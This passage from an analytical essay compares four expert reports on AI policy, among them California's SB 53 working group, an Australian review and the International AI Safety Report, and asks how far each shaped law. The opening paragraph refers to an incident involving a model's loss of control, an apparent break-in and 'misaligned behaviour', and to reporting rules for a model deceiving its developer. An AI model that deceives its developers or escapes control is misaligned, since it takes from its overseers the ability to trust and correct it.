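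If the 15-day limit in California's SB 53 had applied to the incident from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But under that law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer is also reportable, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody might therefore not have counted, and any report would have gone to an office in California. The Australian recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour" without requiring an injury, so a law based on it could lead to earlier reports of such cases.

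### A report that may not recommend anything

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 backed a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

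The writers may describe the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but may not recommend policies. The rule lets governments that disagree about regulation support the same document. It also makes the document's influence harder to measure. The document has no proposals that a government could adopt or reject, so neither Tama's method nor Zegart's would work on it.

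The 2026 International AI Safety Report still made no policy recommendations, even where the evidence pointed to a gap in policy. For instance, it described the safeguards that companies had added against weapons misuse. A contractor like Gladstone would have gone on to propose an agency to check them, but the report left that decision to each government.

California is one of the clearest examples of official use. The working group whose advice shaped SB 53 cited the safety report as evidence and adopted its division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and harms to society as a whole. This was an indirect, conceptual use, and nobody could say which clause of the law would have been different without the report.

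Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The code and the safety report cover many of the same concerns, but this is poor evidence that officials learned from the report, because Bengio worked on both. Governments' willingness to pay for a second edition shows that they value having the report, but not that any of them made a decision because of it.

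Support for the report has also narrowed. Time reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition, although most of the leading developers are American. The report is public, so Congress and state legislators can still use it, but federal officials are less likely to cite a document their government chose not to support.

The United Nations has had more trouble with a similar idea. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and told it to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel's 2026 brief therefore faced opposition that had little to do with its evidence.

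A UN panel can claim to represent far more countries than the group Britain organised to write Bengio's report, including many that have no AI industry and will still be affected by AI. But the General Assembly had to approve the panel's members, which makes it easy for governments that dislike its findings to call them political. Bengio's group has less formal standing but more freedom. Neither can require governments to respond to its findings.

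### Comparing the four

| | US commission | California working group | Australian review | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's power to act | Congress could pass the laws itself | The governor could sign or veto a bill | The prime minister could direct departments and propose laws | Each government could act only at home |
| Ready-made legal text | Yes, the commission's own | Not in the report, but Wiener had a bill in progress | None | None, since it may not recommend policy |
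| Timing | Matched to the annual defence bill | Three months before the legislature's final vote | Within five months of the break-in | Matched to summits, which pass no laws |
| Follow-up staff | A private project that the chair funded | Wiener's office; the group had no permanent staff | The officials who wrote it | A secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Result by December 2026 | Many small proposals enacted, several large ones not | A law in force | All 18 recommendations accepted, but no new law | Some borrowed ideas |
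| Evidence of the link | Good for particular provisions | Strong, because the law names the group | Good for acceptance, weak for the regulator | Weak |

The availability of a draft bill is the factor most closely associated with new law. Both American reports that led to statutes had one, written either by the experts themselves or by a senator. This may be because turning advice into wording that a court can apply requires someone with time, legal skill and a wish to see it pass. A bill in progress shows that such a person already exists.

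The draft may therefore be a sign of political support rather than a cause of success. Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models for more than a year before the working group reported, and he would probably have tried again without its report. Australia may also pass a law in 2027 even though it had no draft in November 2026, which would weaken the pattern considerably.

Nobody can tell from these four cases whether a powerful sponsor who gets a report at a bad time does better than a weak one who gets it at a good time. Congress, Newsom and Albanese all had real power, and each received advice when a decision was near. The international report had neither a powerful sponsor nor a decision near at hand. If each of the four factors in the table were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them.

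The role of follow-up staff is no clearer. The international report has the most stable secretariat and the least visible effect on decisions, but its staff are employed to produce the next edition and don't lobby for the previous one. The Australian officials can press other departments to act because they work for the prime minister, while Schmidt's project could only rely on persuasion.

The choice of cases is another problem. These reports are well known partly because something happened after them, and a report that was ignored would be much less likely to appear in a comparison like this one. A government that already intends to act is also more likely to ask for advice, choose sympathetic experts and publish the result.

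New York's legislature passed a frontier AI safety bill in June 2025, a few days before California's working group published its final report, and had not commissioned a similar report of its own. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. So a state legislature could pass a bill without an expert panel, though California's law, and perhaps through it the panel's report, influenced what New York enacted.
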